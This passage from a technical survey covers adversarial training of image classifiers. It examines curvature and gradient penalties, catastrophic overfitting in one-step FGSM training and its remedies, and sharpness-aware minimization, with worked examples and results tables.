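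Penalizing r alone also limits the gradient term. For squared error, if the network's output is close to linear in the input, the curvature term is approximately the square of the output change caused by δ, and the gradient term is approximately that change multiplied by twice the prediction error. Hence |⟨δ, g⟩| ≤ 2√(L·r). The one-weight model at θ = 1 reaches this bound exactly, since L = 1 and r = 0.01 give 0.2, which equals the penalty there. Qin and colleagues prove a version with a slightly looser constant, and a similar bound for cross-entropy that weakens when the model gives the correct class a low probability. This complicates the conclusion about CURE, because a penalty on curvature may work partly by shrinking the gradient. An ablation suggests that the explicit gradient term still matters. Removing it from LLR lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 under the multi-targeted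 attack and by 5.7 points on ImageNet under the untargeted one.

Qin and colleagues also attacked a published CURE model and measured 37.57% accuracy, below the 41.4% in the original paper. The attacked model's clean accuracy of 80.76% doesn't match either network reported there, so the two figures may come from different weights. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's results with either its public code or their own. They also failed to reproduce LLR's results, and report that another group had failed before them. LLR's reported results come from a demanding attack, but the team that proposed the method ran it. The error r proved useful elsewhere, for example in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), which penalizes it to prevent the sudden collapse of one-step training.

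### SOAR: bounding the second-order worst case

Ma and colleagues designed their Second-Order Adversarial Regularizer (SOAR) to include the gradient and the Hessian together. They avoid the NP-hard ℓ∞ problem by enlarging the box to the ℓ2 ball that encloses it, whose radius is √d·ε. They then append a 1 to δ and combine the gradient and Hessian into one matrix M with blocks H, g, gᵀ and 1, so that

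⟨g, δ⟩ + ½δᵀHδ = ½(δ, 1)ᵀM(δ, 1) − ½

The squared length of (δ, 1) is at most dε² + 1, so the right-hand side is at most ½(dε² + 1) times the largest singular value of M, minus ½. To avoid computing M, they replace the singular value with the average length of Mz for a random Gaussian vector z, which requires only differences of input gradients.

This last replacement is not quite valid. The root-mean-square length of Mz bounds the singular value, but the plain average can be up to a fifth smaller. If the loss is flat around x, the published bound falls below the clean loss whenever dε² is less than about 0.25. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, dε² is about 3, and the larger problem is that the bound is loose. At the end of training, Ma and colleagues' attacks reached a loss of 7.0 in the box and 20.15 in the ball.

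When the model is confident, as in the third row of the logistic table, the gradient and the Hessian both vanish, so the regularizer has no effect. SOAR with derivatives taken at the clean input produced networks with an average confidence of 99.99%. Ma and colleagues therefore take one attack step with half the budget, compute the loss and its derivatives there, and use the other half of the budget in the regularizer.

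The next table gives accuracy at 8/255 for ResNet-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first-order column uses the ℓ1 gradient penalty with the same kind of starting step.

| Attack | PGD training | First-order penalty | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64% | 65.84% | 87.95% |
| PGD-20, cross-entropy | 42.86% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, score differences, targeted | 38.99% | 27.56% | 18.25% |
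| Square Attack, no gradients | 47.84% | 35.92% | 35.94% |

SOAR leads by 13 points under PGD-20 but trails by 21 under the targeted attack, where even the first-order penalty does better. On the SOAR network, Square Attack also finds many successful perturbations that cross-entropy PGD misses, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. On the PGD-trained network, Square Attack is the weaker of the two. The SOAR network's average confidence was still 97.7%, compared with 70.3% after PGD training, so the half-budget step had not removed the problem.

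Ma and colleagues reported these failures themselves and limited the claim in their abstract to PGD attacks that use cross-entropy. They argue that masking can't explain all of the robustness, since gradient-free attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero. That is fair, but the lower figure is the right one to compare with other defences. Under the targeted attack at 4/255, accuracy was 52.64% for SOAR and 60.11% for PGD training, so SOAR did not regain its advantage at the smaller budget.

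### How much should an activation function curve?

In a smooth network, some of the curvature comes from the output loss and the rest from the activation functions. One can therefore change it through the architecture, without a penalty. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested three families of activation functions. Each has a parameter α that sets its largest second derivative, which always occurs at zero:

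- Softplus, ln(1 + e^(αx))/α, has a largest second derivative of α/4.
- Swish, x/(1 + e^(−αx)), has α/2.
- A third form, derived from Swish, has α.

They varied α from 1 to 50, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an existing adversarial training method, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The three families gave different curves when accuracy was plotted against α, but nearly the same curve when it was plotted against the largest second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the second derivative reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. The same range was best for a wider network, for two other training methods and for CIFAR-100.

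| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mish | 0.362 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| Swish, α = 1 | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

Yu and colleagues argue that too little curvature hurts because the units become almost linear and the network loses capacity. Clean accuracy after ordinary training also fell when the second derivative dropped below 4. They attribute the harm from too much curvature to a sharper loss. They derive how the activation's second derivative enters the diagonal of the Hessian, and find that the size of this diagonal is smallest when the second derivative is between 4 and 10. But this Hessian is taken with respect to the weights rather than the inputs, and they measured it on networks with ordinary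 training, so the result does not show that the best activations make the robust loss easier to approximate from the clean input.

The table also shows limits to how well the rule applies to other functions. ELU has a larger second derivative than GELU but is 8.6 points less robust, and ReLU, with infinite curvature at its kink, is within 0.4 points of GELU. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences are weak evidence, although the three-point gain over GELU appeared in all three families.

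The range from 4 to 10 also depends on the scale of the inputs to the units, so it could differ for another network. Within each family, the function with parameter α satisfies f_α(x) = f_1(αx)/α. A network with parameter α therefore computes the same function as a network with α = 1 whose incoming weights and biases are multiplied by α and whose outgoing weights are divided by α. This means a small α cannot reduce capacity in principle, but it does change which functions training reaches from a standard initialization with weight decay.

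An older paper, *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), finds that low-curvature activations largely mitigate robust overfitting, the widening gap between training and test robustness late in adversarial training. The two findings are compatible, since a network with less capacity can have both a smaller gap and lower final accuracy. Qin and colleagues used softplus units whose second derivative was at most 0.25, far below the 2026 range, and their networks were still competitive with the best of 2019.

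## One-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

One-step adversarial training matches gradient-penalty training only to first order in ε. At ε = 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, the higher-order terms can come to dominate, and a network that has gained robustness for many epochs can then lose all of it within a single epoch.

### How a network can defeat its own training attack

When the loss is nonlinear in the input within S, the FGSM point may be far from any maximizer, and Danskin's theorem no longer justifies using the weight gradient at that point. Training can then lower the loss at the FGSM point by making the loss more nonlinear, until the FGSM step no longer reaches a point with high loss.

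Suppose that the correct class leads by 0.75 on some image, and that the attacker moves every pixel by a fraction u of the budget, in the sign of the input gradient. A single weight θ controls how much the lead bends, so that the attack lowers it by

(1+θ)u − 2θu²

FGSM always uses u = 1, which lowers the lead by 1 − θ, whereas the slope at the clean input predicts a drop of 1 + θ.

| θ | Drop predicted by the slope | Drop under FGSM | Largest drop | Fraction u that causes it |
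|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 9 | −7 | 1.27 | 0.28 |

The loss falls as the lead grows, so every FGSM training step increases θ. At first this is correct, since up to θ = 1/3 the FGSM point is the true maximizer and the largest drop in the lead shrinks. Beyond that, FGSM overshoots the maximizer, and after θ = 1 the largest drop grows again while the training loss keeps falling. Above θ ≈ 3.7, a partial step makes the model misclassify. By then a full FGSM step increases the lead, so a model can be more accurate on FGSM inputs than on clean ones.

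A gradient penalty would push θ the other way, because the slope at the clean input grows with θ. This may be why the penalized Swin-B never collapsed, although the FGSM-trained one did.

Mądry and colleagues observed this failure in 2017. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM inputs at 8/255, classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. Training on PGD inputs instead raised accuracy under PGD to 45.8%. They concluded that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations, which the network can overfit. They also noted that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

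### Random starts and a robust classifier in six minutes

Researchers largely gave up on one-step training until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reported that it works if the single PGD step, of size α, starts from a random point of S. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Attack during training | Clean | PGD | Training time |
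|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean input | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

PGD-7 is 4.6 points more robust here than one-step training, although Wong and colleagues called their method as effective as PGD training. The fairest measure of the time saved is how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy, which was 6.3 minutes with one step and 17.5 minutes with PGD-7. Both benefit from half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. These changes explain much of the speedup over the original PGD code, which took 83 hours on the same hardware. On ImageNet, one-step training took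 12 hours on four GPUs and reached robust accuracy of 43.4% at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255.

The robustness is real, at least on small networks. For an MNIST classifier small enough for exact verification, a solver proved that for 96.8% of test digits, no perturbation of size 0.1 could fool the one-step network, compared with 96.7% for PGD training.

Wong and colleagues called the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images. The drop is so abrupt that a five-step PGD attack on one batch at the end of each epoch is enough to detect it. Stopping training at that point gave the first row 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

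They suggested that the collapse comes from a lack of diversity in the training perturbations. When FGSM starts from the clean input, it changes each pixel by exactly ε, −ε or 0, so the network may learn to resist only those values. As evidence, they found that when PGD attacked a collapsed network, the pixel changes in successful perturbations fell between 0 and ±ε more often than they did for a healthy network.

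### Step length instead of diversity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the diversity explanation. They trained with PGD-10 but moved every perturbation to a corner of S, so that each pixel changed by exactly ε or −ε. If interior perturbations were necessary, this network should have collapsed. It reached 50.64% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

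They proposed that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Clipping removes part of the step, and with d inputs and a = α/ε, the root-mean-square ℓ2 length is

ε√d · √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

For the recommended step of 1.25ε, this is about 0.89 of the length of the FGSM perturbation, the same as changing every pixel by 7/255 instead of 8/255. For a step of 2ε it equals the full length, which fits the collapse at 16/255. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, without a random start. With early stopping it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step.

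In the example with θ, an attack with u = 0.5 lowers the lead by 0.5 whatever θ is, so bending the surface does not reduce the training loss under this attack.

A shorter step only raises the perturbation radius at which training collapses. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

### GradAlign

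Andriushchenko and Flammarion then measured how linear the loss is inside S. Their gradient alignment is the average, over examples and over random η in S, of

cos(∇xL(θ, x, y), ∇xL(θ, x+η, y))

It equals 1 when the input gradient points in the same direction throughout S. FGSM is then exact even if the gradient's length varies, because every coordinate of the gradient keeps its sign and moving the input in the direction of those signs always raises the loss.

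In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. Within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before that, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%.

They found the same pattern in a network with a single layer of four convolutional filters, trained at 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, so random noise switched many of its ReLU units on. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the large network, because removing the filter restored the linearity, but they could not identify the filters responsible in deep networks. They also proved that random initial weights give the simple network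 high alignment in the limit of many filters and image patches, which helps explain why FGSM training starts well.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds the term λ(1 − gradient alignment) to the FGSM training loss. Unlike the input-gradient penalty, this term depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. GradAlign requires differentiating two input gradients with respect to the weights, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM.

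GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255 and also at 24/255 and 32/255, and on SVHN up to 12/255. It also narrowed the gap between one-step training and PGD-10 training. At 16/255, PGD-10 training reached 30.65%, while the random start with early stopping reached 22.24%. The comparison slightly favours GradAlign because the researchers chose λ on the test sets. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large budgets, so adding attack steps does not always prevent the collapse.

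### ELLE: local linearity without double backpropagation

Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed a cheaper penalty, ELLE, in 2024. It compares losses instead of gradients. ELLE takes two random points a and b near x, inside the budget, and a random point c = ta + (1−t)b between them. If the loss were linear, its value at c would be the same weighted average of its values at a and b. ELLE penalizes the squared difference. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, that difference is

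½t(1−t)(a−b)ᵀH(a−b)

so the penalty measures curvature along a random direction. It needs three more loss evaluations but no derivative of a derivative.

How much ELLE saves depends on the method it is compared with. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that ELLE stayed robust on datasets where several less demanding methods failed, but needed substantially more compute or memory than theirs.

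### What causes the collapse

Several lines of evidence now support the curvature explanation. Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, the same pattern as in the example with θ. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network is robust to the step size used in training but fails at others.

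Warning signs appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes abnormal adversarial examples, for which the FGSM step lowers the loss. It reports that a few of them occur while the network is still robust, as at θ = 2 in the table, and that penalizing them prevents the collapse.

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, uses the curvature to choose the step size. Let g be the input gradient at the start, p its sign vector and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope along p changes from ‖g‖₁ to ⟨p, g′⟩. If the loss is quadratic, the slope reaches zero at the distance

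α / (1 − ⟨p, g′⟩/‖g‖₁)

At θ = 4 in the example, the slope is 5 at the clean input and −11 after a full step, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 11/5) = 0.31 of the budget, which is exactly where the peak lies. The backward pass for the weight update can also produce g′ with almost no extra computation. SORA applies a running average of the estimate to the next batch, replaces α with a fixed constant, and draws each pixel's step size at random between zero and the estimated best size.

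Teymourian and colleagues attribute SORA's success partly to this variety, but it contributed little in their ablation. On PathMNIST, a set of small pathology images, SORA reached 45.56% under PGD-10, compared with 45.35% without the random draw and 17.23% without the adaptive step size. Together with the corner experiment, these results suggest that the step's length relative to the curvature matters far more than variety.

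Other researchers have looked for the cause in the data. Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported in 2022 that adding simple class-specific patterns to the training images causes the collapse at much smaller perturbation budgets than usual. The experiment changes only the data, so it is good evidence that easy but fragile features can cause the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares networks before and after the collapse and finds that they lose almost all the features shared between classes. The comparison can't show whether losing these features causes the collapse or results from it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a planted trigger. On that view, the FGSM perturbation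 is the trigger.

These accounts are compatible with the curvature explanation, because a network may have to bend its loss surface to rely on such a feature or trigger. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks instead why training does not undo the damage. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence than old ones. In the 100 batches around the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% for the current weights, while the average weights stayed at 44–46%. Along a straight line from the average weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Because the loss changes so little, it gives gradient descent almost no push back toward the average weights.

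The loss may be less flat than that figure suggests. Pan's protocol uses strong label smoothing, which replaces the correct label with a mixture of all the classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, even a perfect classifier has a loss of roughly 1.5, and guessing gives 2.3, so 7.5% is a sizeable part of the available range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw accuracy under FGSM double during the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a training loss that barely changes.

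Pan's remedy resets the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, the underlying method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while 10 points gave 7.94%. The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the averaged weights drift too.

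### Sparse attacks

A sparse attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks against such attacks and tested them against attacks on at most 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with a 20-step attack and 0.0% after training with a one-step attack.

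Here the one-step attack chooses the wrong pixels, so changing the step length cannot fix it. When Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down to various fractions of their size, the network's accuracy never fell below 69.1%, although a stronger attack fooled it on every image. They also found GradAlign and adaptive step sizes ineffective or insufficient in this setting.

They also argue that the robust loss is rougher in the weights, because the jumps in the weight gradient that Liu and colleagues analysed can grow with the distance between two worst perturbations. For the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that ℓ2 distance is at most about 3.5. If a perturbation can change 360 pixel values, the distance can reach about 27.

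Their method therefore smooths the loss with soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes, and with a loss that trades off clean against robust accuracy. With the trade-off loss alone, a one-step version of the TRADES method reached 31.0% robust accuracy, compared with zero for ordinary one-step training and 61.7% for 20-step TRADES. Zhong and colleagues report that their full method eliminates the collapse and greatly narrows the gap to the 20-step version.

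### Budgets that one-step training now handles

One-step training is now reliable enough to compete with multi-step training at 8/255 on the standard sets of small photographs. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack from a 2026 benchmark, as Pan reports. Tiny-ImageNet contains shrunken ImageNet photographs, and LIET is a one-step method from 2025. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so plain FGSM does not score zero.

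| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

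ELLE's CIFAR-10 result has a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce this result, so ELLE probably still collapses occasionally in this setup. Pan's training takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD. Pan co-wrote both the benchmark and LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful.

A method that works at 8/255 on one dataset can fail at the same budget on another. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured AutoAttack accuracy of 0.42% for FGSM, 1.90% for a method that starts from stronger noise, and 1.89% for the penalty on abnormal examples. SORA reached 35.54% with the same settings it used elsewhere. On ImageNet-100 the results were much closer, at 15.52% for the stronger-noise method, 17.18% for the penalty, and 18.56% for SORA.

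On full ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM and GradAlign did not. They did not repeat these runs with other random seeds. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign's results between 8/255 and 16/255 are the best evidence here that one-step training can remain stable above 8/255, though GradAlign is still less robust than PGD-10 training.

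## Sharpness-aware minimization: the same construction applied to weights

One-step adversarial training moves each input uphill on the loss and then uses the weight gradient at the moved input. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) similarly moves the weights uphill, computes the weight gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to make image classifiers more accurate on ordinary test images. SAM uses the worst case only for training, with no attacker involved.

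### The objective and its motive

Write L(θ) for the average clean loss over the training set and v for a change to the weights. SAM minimizes

max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ+v)

The radius ρ is the perturbation budget in weight space, and Foret and colleagues found 0.05 to be a good default. The sharpness at θ is the maximum loss within distance ρ of θ, minus L(θ). It is large in a narrow minimum, where a small step raises the loss a lot, and small in a flat one.

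The motive is generalization. A network with more weights than training examples can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these do much better on new data than others. Earlier studies had found that flatter minima tend to do better. Foret and colleagues supported the idea with a bound that holds with high probability over the choice of training set:

loss on new data ≤ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ+v) + h(‖θ‖₂²/ρ²)

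Here h is an increasing function that also depends on the number of weights k and the number of training examples n. By the proof, the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever ‖θ‖₂ is greater than ρ√(e^(4n/k) − 1), so the bound is trivial for a loss between 0 and 1. With 100 weights per training example and ρ = 0.05, that threshold is about 0.01, and a trained network's weight norm is far larger. The bound therefore motivates an objective but does not predict how well any realistic network will perform.

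The proof also starts from random Gaussian perturbations of the weights and uses the maximum only at the end, as an upper bound on their average effect. Read literally, the argument supports random perturbations at least as much as worst-case ones.

### Two gradients per step

SAM approximates the maximum with the linearization behind the gradient penalty. Each training step does the following:

1. Compute the weight gradient g = ∇L(θ) on a batch.
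2. Shift the weights by v̂ = ρg/‖g‖₂, the worst change of length ρ if the loss were linear.
3. Compute the weight gradient at θ+v̂ on the same batch.
4. Return to θ and take the optimizer's step with the gradient from step 3.

The dual-norm formula also gives the weight shift for other norms. With an ℓ∞ budget, each weight moves by ρ, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Foret and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and got better accuracy with the ℓ2 version.

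Let H be the Hessian of the loss in the weights. A Taylor expansion of the gradient in step 3 gives

∇L(θ+v̂) = g + Hv̂ + terms of order ρ² = g + ρHg/‖g‖₂ + terms of order ρ²

The derivative of ‖∇L‖₂ with respect to θ is Hg/‖g‖₂, so the first two terms are exactly the gradient of

L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖₂

To first order in ρ, the loss that SAM minimizes equals the training loss plus ρ times the norm of the weight gradient. SAM computes a second gradient at the shifted weights, which approximates the gradient of this penalty with a finite difference and avoids double backpropagation. For example, take a model with one weight θ = 1, loss (θ − 2)² and ρ = 0.1. The gradient is −2, so SAM shifts the weight to 0.9, where the loss is 1.21 and the gradient is −2.2. The penalized loss at θ = 1 is 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, and its gradient is also −2.2. The two gradients match because the gradient of a quadratic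 loss is linear, which makes the finite difference exact.

The two methods compare as follows.

| | One-step adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Each example's input | The weights, once for the whole batch |
| Common budget | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ρ = 0.05 |
| Uphill step | ε·sign(∇xL) | ρ∇θL/‖∇θL‖₂ |
| Weight gradient taken at | (θ, x+δ) | (θ+v̂, x) |
| First-order objective | L + ε‖∇xL‖₁ | L + ρ‖∇θL‖₂ |
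| Second derivatives involved | Mixed, in weights and inputs | Hessian in the weights |
| Penalty at a minimum of the clean loss | Can be positive | Zero |
| Goal | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean test images |

Step 4 holds the shift fixed, although v̂ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem permits this when the shift is an exact maximizer, but v̂ is only the maximizer of the linearized loss. Differentiating L(θ+v̂(θ)) in full adds a term that is, to leading order,

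(ρ²/‖g‖₂) · H P H g/‖g‖₂

where P removes the component along g. For a fixed gradient length this term is of order ρ² and does not affect the first-order result. But it is divided by ‖g‖₂, so it becomes important when the gradient shrinks late in training.

An ablation by Foret and colleagues fits this calculation. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without the extra term. The two update directions were almost identical during the first half of training but diverged near convergence. The network trained without the term had the lower test error, for reasons the researchers called "quite unclear".

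### The gains and their cost

On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered the test error of a wide residual network with strong data augmentation from 2.2% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, it lowered the best error of a ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%. The weights also ended in flatter regions. In one network, the largest eigenvalue of H at convergence was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

Sharpness-aware minimization computes two gradients per step, which doubles the computation, so a fair comparison gives ordinary training twice as many epochs. The next table makes this comparison using the ImageNet error rates that Foret and colleagues report.

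| Network | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

SAM helps the larger networks and the longer runs, where ordinary training has begun to overfit, but it does not help the ResNet-50 with the smaller compute budget.

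SAM also helps when some training labels are wrong. After Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a ResNet-32 reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test images with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM. But in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) trained with 60% wrong labels and found that SAM eventually fits them too, so it still needs early stopping.

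### A better search for the worst weights does not help

If SAM works because it lowers the worst loss near the weights, a stronger search for the worst weights should work better. A stronger search does help with input attacks, since PGD training gives robustness at budgets where FGSM training can collapse. Foret and colleagues tested this for SAM by varying the number of ascent steps, with 20 training runs per setting.

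| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10 error | Estimated sharpness | CIFAR-100 error | Estimated sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 0.17 | 16.72% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.76% | 0.82 | 16.59% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.73% | 1.49 | 16.62% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2.77% | 2.26 | 16.60% | 2.82 |

The estimated sharpness rises with the number of steps, probably because a longer search finds weights with higher loss. The extra steps don't change the error on CIFAR-10, and they improve it by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-100.

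Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and batches of 1,024 images, a 100-step search revealed up to ten times as much sharpness as a single step. But training with ten steps gave no noticeable improvement. On CIFAR-10 it only moved the best radius ρ from 0.1 to 0.05, perhaps because the stronger search made the same ρ too large.

*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) offers a geometric reason why more accurate maximization can give a less useful update. SAM computes a gradient at the shifted weights but applies it at the original ones. In plots of the loss around the current weights, the gradient computed after one ascent step, when applied at the original weights, pointed roughly toward the highest loss nearby, and did so more accurately than the local gradient. The gradient computed after a second ascent step pointed toward high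 loss from its own position, but toward a fairly flat region when applied at the original weights. Adversarial training on inputs does not have this problem in the same form, since it computes and applies the gradient at the same weights.

### One shift per batch or one per example

Adversarial training finds a separate worst perturbation for each example and then averages the losses, whereas the SAM objective averages the losses first and finds one worst weight perturbation for all the examples together. Foret and colleagues also introduced m-sharpness, which falls between the two. It splits the data into groups of m examples, finds a worst weight perturbation for each group, and averages the resulting losses. This happens automatically when several processors share a batch and each computes its own perturbation.

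To first order, the penalty is then ρ times the average length of the groups' gradients. If two examples have weight gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4), their average gradient is zero, so the penalty for m = 2 is zero. For m = 1 the penalty is 5ρ, because each gradient has length 5. A smaller m always gives an equal or larger worst-case loss, because a separate change for each group can raise the loss at least as much as one shared change.

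The size of m matters more than the quality of the search. Foret and colleagues found that smaller values tended to give lower test error, and that m-sharpness predicted the gap between training and test performance better as m decreased. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared four ways of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: ordinary training, random weight perturbations, SAM with the shift computed on a different batch from the descent step, and SAM with m = 128. Only the last substantially improved test error. With batches of 1,024 images and m = 1,024, SAM improved test error by only about 0.2 points.

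These results are hard to explain with the generalization bound, which applies most directly to random perturbations and to the maximum over the full dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that extending the bound to m = 128 makes it looser, so ranking methods by the bound would put the best one last.

They also tested two simple explanations for the effect of m. The first was that a smaller group might make the one-step search more accurate, but ten-step searches did not help. The second was that a smaller group might strengthen the regularizing effect of BatchNorm, which grows as the batch shrinks. But the advantage of a small m remained with group normalization in place of BatchNorm, and group normalization does not mix statistics between images.

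Flatness alone does not explain the gains either. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, measured by m-sharpness with m = 128. The flatter network had higher test error on both CIFAR-10 (6.80% against 6.17%) and CIFAR-100 (28.31% against 25.06%). At any given batch size, the SAM network was flatter and had lower test error, so sharpness is still somewhat informative about generalization.

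Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose instead that SAM changes which of the many perfect fits the training reaches. They proved this for a linear model whose coefficients are β = w₊² − w₋², with squared error and more coefficients than examples. Gradient descent on this model, started with all weights equal to α, finds a solution with a small ℓ1 norm when α is small and a small ℓ2 norm when α is large. Solutions with a small ℓ1 norm usually have few large coefficients. For infinitesimal learning rates and small ρ, SAM acts like gradient descent with α multiplied by roughly e^(−ρΔ), which makes α smaller. Δ is typically n times as large for m = 1 as for the full dataset of n examples. With 20 examples, if SAM with m = 1 shrinks α to 37% of its value, the full-dataset version shrinks it only to 95%. When the true solution is sparse, a smaller α should generalize better, and their simulations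 supported this.

The theorem covers only this model, but it fits one observation about deep networks. Δ adds up the training loss over the run, so SAM can have an effect if it is used before the loss is close to zero. In 1,000-epoch runs, switching from ordinary training to SAM for about the last 10% of epochs clearly lowered the test error. Using SAM only for the first 70% of epochs on CIFAR-100 gave no benefit over ordinary training. The late switch needed a larger radius, 0.4 on CIFAR-10 instead of the usual 0.1, but it needs only about 10% more computation than ordinary training.

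### Which curvature SAM reduces

At a minimum of the clean loss, the gradient is zero and so is the first-order penalty. The second-order terms then determine which minimum SAM selects, and they depend on how the direction of the shift is chosen. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) works this out for three versions of the objective in the limit of small ρ.

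- The worst-direction loss, max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ+v), exceeds L by about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of H.
- The ascent-direction loss, L(θ+v̂), penalizes ρ²/2 times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.
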